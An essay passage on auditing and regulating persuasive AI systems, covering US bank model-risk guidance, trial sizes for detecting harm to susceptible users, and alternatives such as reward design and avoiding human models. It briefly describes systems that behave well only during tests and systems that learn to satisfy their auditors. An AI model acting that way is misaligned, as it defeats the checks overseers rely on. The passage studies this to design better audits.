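In April 2026, US supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and excludes AI agents and generative AI such as chatbots. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. In the accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

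The OCC's framework for examiners, issued in November 2026, partly fills the gap. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" and suggests stronger controls where failure would do more damage. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that a bank's monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A bank that ran the savings adviser could follow this by tracking the few customers who borrow to save. But the framework sets no enforceable standards.

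### Auditing the model set

An auditor could begin by asking to see the system's worst-case model of a person, which would show whom the system protects when ordinary planning documents might not. The savings adviser protects the company's objective if its worst case is a customer who ignores advice, but it protects the customer if its worst case is someone who follows the advice into debt.

The auditor could then test whether the set contains the people the system meets. The developer would commit in advance to a range of responses for a group it had not used to build the model, and the auditor would run the system on that group and count the responses that fell outside the range. The auditor should choose the group, since developers have an incentive to pick one that resembles their existing users. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest starting with people whose dialect or country the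 simulator represents badly.

The Federal Reserve and OCC described a related test for bank models, called back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. They did not accept good performance on held-back data from the development period as a substitute, because a model has to keep working when conditions change. For a persuasive system, the later test period should be long enough for users to get used to its tactics.

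Measured effects on the most susceptible people matter most for the person rule, and large average samples are a poor way to find them. Suppose 2% of users lose one standard deviation of well-being and everyone else is unaffected. The average loss is then 0.02 standard deviations. A trial that compares the system with a neutral version, and has the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, needs about

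15.7 / d²

people in each group. For the average loss that is about 39,000 people per group. If the auditor can identify susceptible people beforehand and recruit only them, the loss is a full standard deviation and 16 per group are enough. Finding those 32 people would mean screening about 1,600.

What makes a person susceptible may not be known beforehand. An auditor who searches the results for a group that did badly will usually find one by chance, and so must check the finding on a fresh sample. Trials of this kind also expose people to the harm they are meant to detect, so they would need informed consent, a rule for stopping early and help for anyone who was hurt. The AI Act's exemption for research before release would not excuse a careless trial, because according to the European Commission it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

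Any trial may miss very rare harms. If none of 3,000 users shows severe harm, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. In a service with 10 million users, up to about 10,000 people could still be severely harmed. Regulators would therefore need records from live use, including complaints and follow-up with people who stopped using the service. These records also help detect systems that behave well only during tests. The European Commission gives such behaviour as an example of a deceptive technique that the ban may cover.

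### When there is no model to inspect

An auditor can't check whether a chatbot without an explicit human model chose the plan with the best worst case, because the chatbot may never have compared plans that way. Some researchers look inside language models for traces of a listener's beliefs, but neither finding such traces nor failing to find them would show whether the chatbot uses them to plan.

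The auditor can still examine how developers made the system. If they trained it on simulated users, the auditor can inspect the simulators' instructions and mistakes. If they rewarded it for sales or user ratings, the auditor can find that in the records too. A dishonest developer could hide such records, but a law could require companies to keep them.

Testing behaviour gives firmer evidence. Jiang and colleagues changed only what customers said about their money or feelings and recorded how the advice changed. An auditor could test the savings adviser the same way, giving it the same finances for a confident customer and an anxious one. Both customers should get the same recommendation, unless a different one helps the anxious customer. The auditor doesn't need to know how the chatbot works, but the test will miss any customer weakness the auditor doesn't think to vary.

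So the planner rule has little to apply to in a chatbot like o3, but part of the person rule still applies. An auditor can check the requirement to measure effects on susceptible people in any system that people talk to. The requirement to choose the plan that does best in the worst case would have to become a limit on the harm the auditor finds.

### Other ways to protect people

A regulator could skip the human model and limit the strength of influence directly. But a cap on how far beliefs may move treats good and bad evidence alike. Strong trial results should take a Bayesian patient from 40% to 86% confidence in the tablets, and a cap of 10 percentage points would prevent an honest app from explaining those results. Limits on the means of persuasion, such as length and speed, avoid this problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its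 advantage over coached debaters. An auditor could check such limits from the logs without predicting anybody's beliefs. However, the limits would slow down a tutor, and they wouldn't stop a chatbot from making a few well-chosen false claims.

Consent and disclosure leave the decision to the person. Somebody who asks an app to help them stop smoking has agreed to be persuaded toward their own aim, unlike a customer whose adviser has a hidden sales target. Disclosure also lets people discount what they hear, as the judge does in Bayesian persuasion. Disclosed persuasion can still be strong: in Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved opinion much further than the covert chatbot did. The European Commission treats visible labels on chatbots as a way to reduce deception, but accepts that some techniques may still work on people who know about them.

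Another approach is to stop the system's reward from depending on how people react, so that it gains nothing by changing anyone's mind. Deleting a target such as "persuade the customer" isn't enough, because Tian and colleagues' simulated robot influenced a person's choice of tray without any such target. Instead, experts could, for instance, score the savings adviser's recommendations before any customer saw them. Inflating the figure wouldn't raise the adviser's reward, so it would recommend the correct 8 points. But noticing that a customer had misunderstood wouldn't raise its reward either, unless the experts scored that too.

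The most thorough alternative is not to model people at all. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI system that designs a city's transport network and supports its design with arguments and statistics. If the system has no model of humans, human approval is fairly independent evidence that the design is good. A system with such a model may have partly fitted the design to what wins approval, which makes that approval weaker evidence. Their argument also applies to the checks described above, since a system that can predict its auditors can learn to satisfy them.

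Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on systems that avoid human models, but did not propose abandoning other systems. Their approach suits engineering problems better than conversation, because language models learn a good deal about people from human-written text, whether or not developers want them to. A savings adviser might use arithmetic to calculate the right increase and a language model only to explain it, which would at least keep predictions about the customer out of the recommendation.

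### The cost to teaching and health advice

A tutor that isn't allowed to model its pupils can't work out which mistake caused a wrong answer, so it has to give everyone the same explanation. A strict honesty rule would forbid the exaggeration that Tian and colleagues' robot used to teach people faster. A strict worst-case rule might forbid any correction that could discourage the most sensitive pupil.

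The same problem arises when a health service considers a reminder about blood-pressure tablets. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, the reminder gets 100 to start taking them and irritates 10 into stopping. A rule that no group may end up worse off than if nothing were sent would block the reminder, and 90 fewer people would take their tablets. If starting is worth 1 to a patient and stopping is worth −1, multiplier preferences would allow the reminder at any θ above about 0.43. At that threshold, the worst-case model exactly reverses the figures, so 10 patients start and 100 stop. A regulator who thinks such a reversal far-fetched could approve the reminder without forming an opinion about θ.
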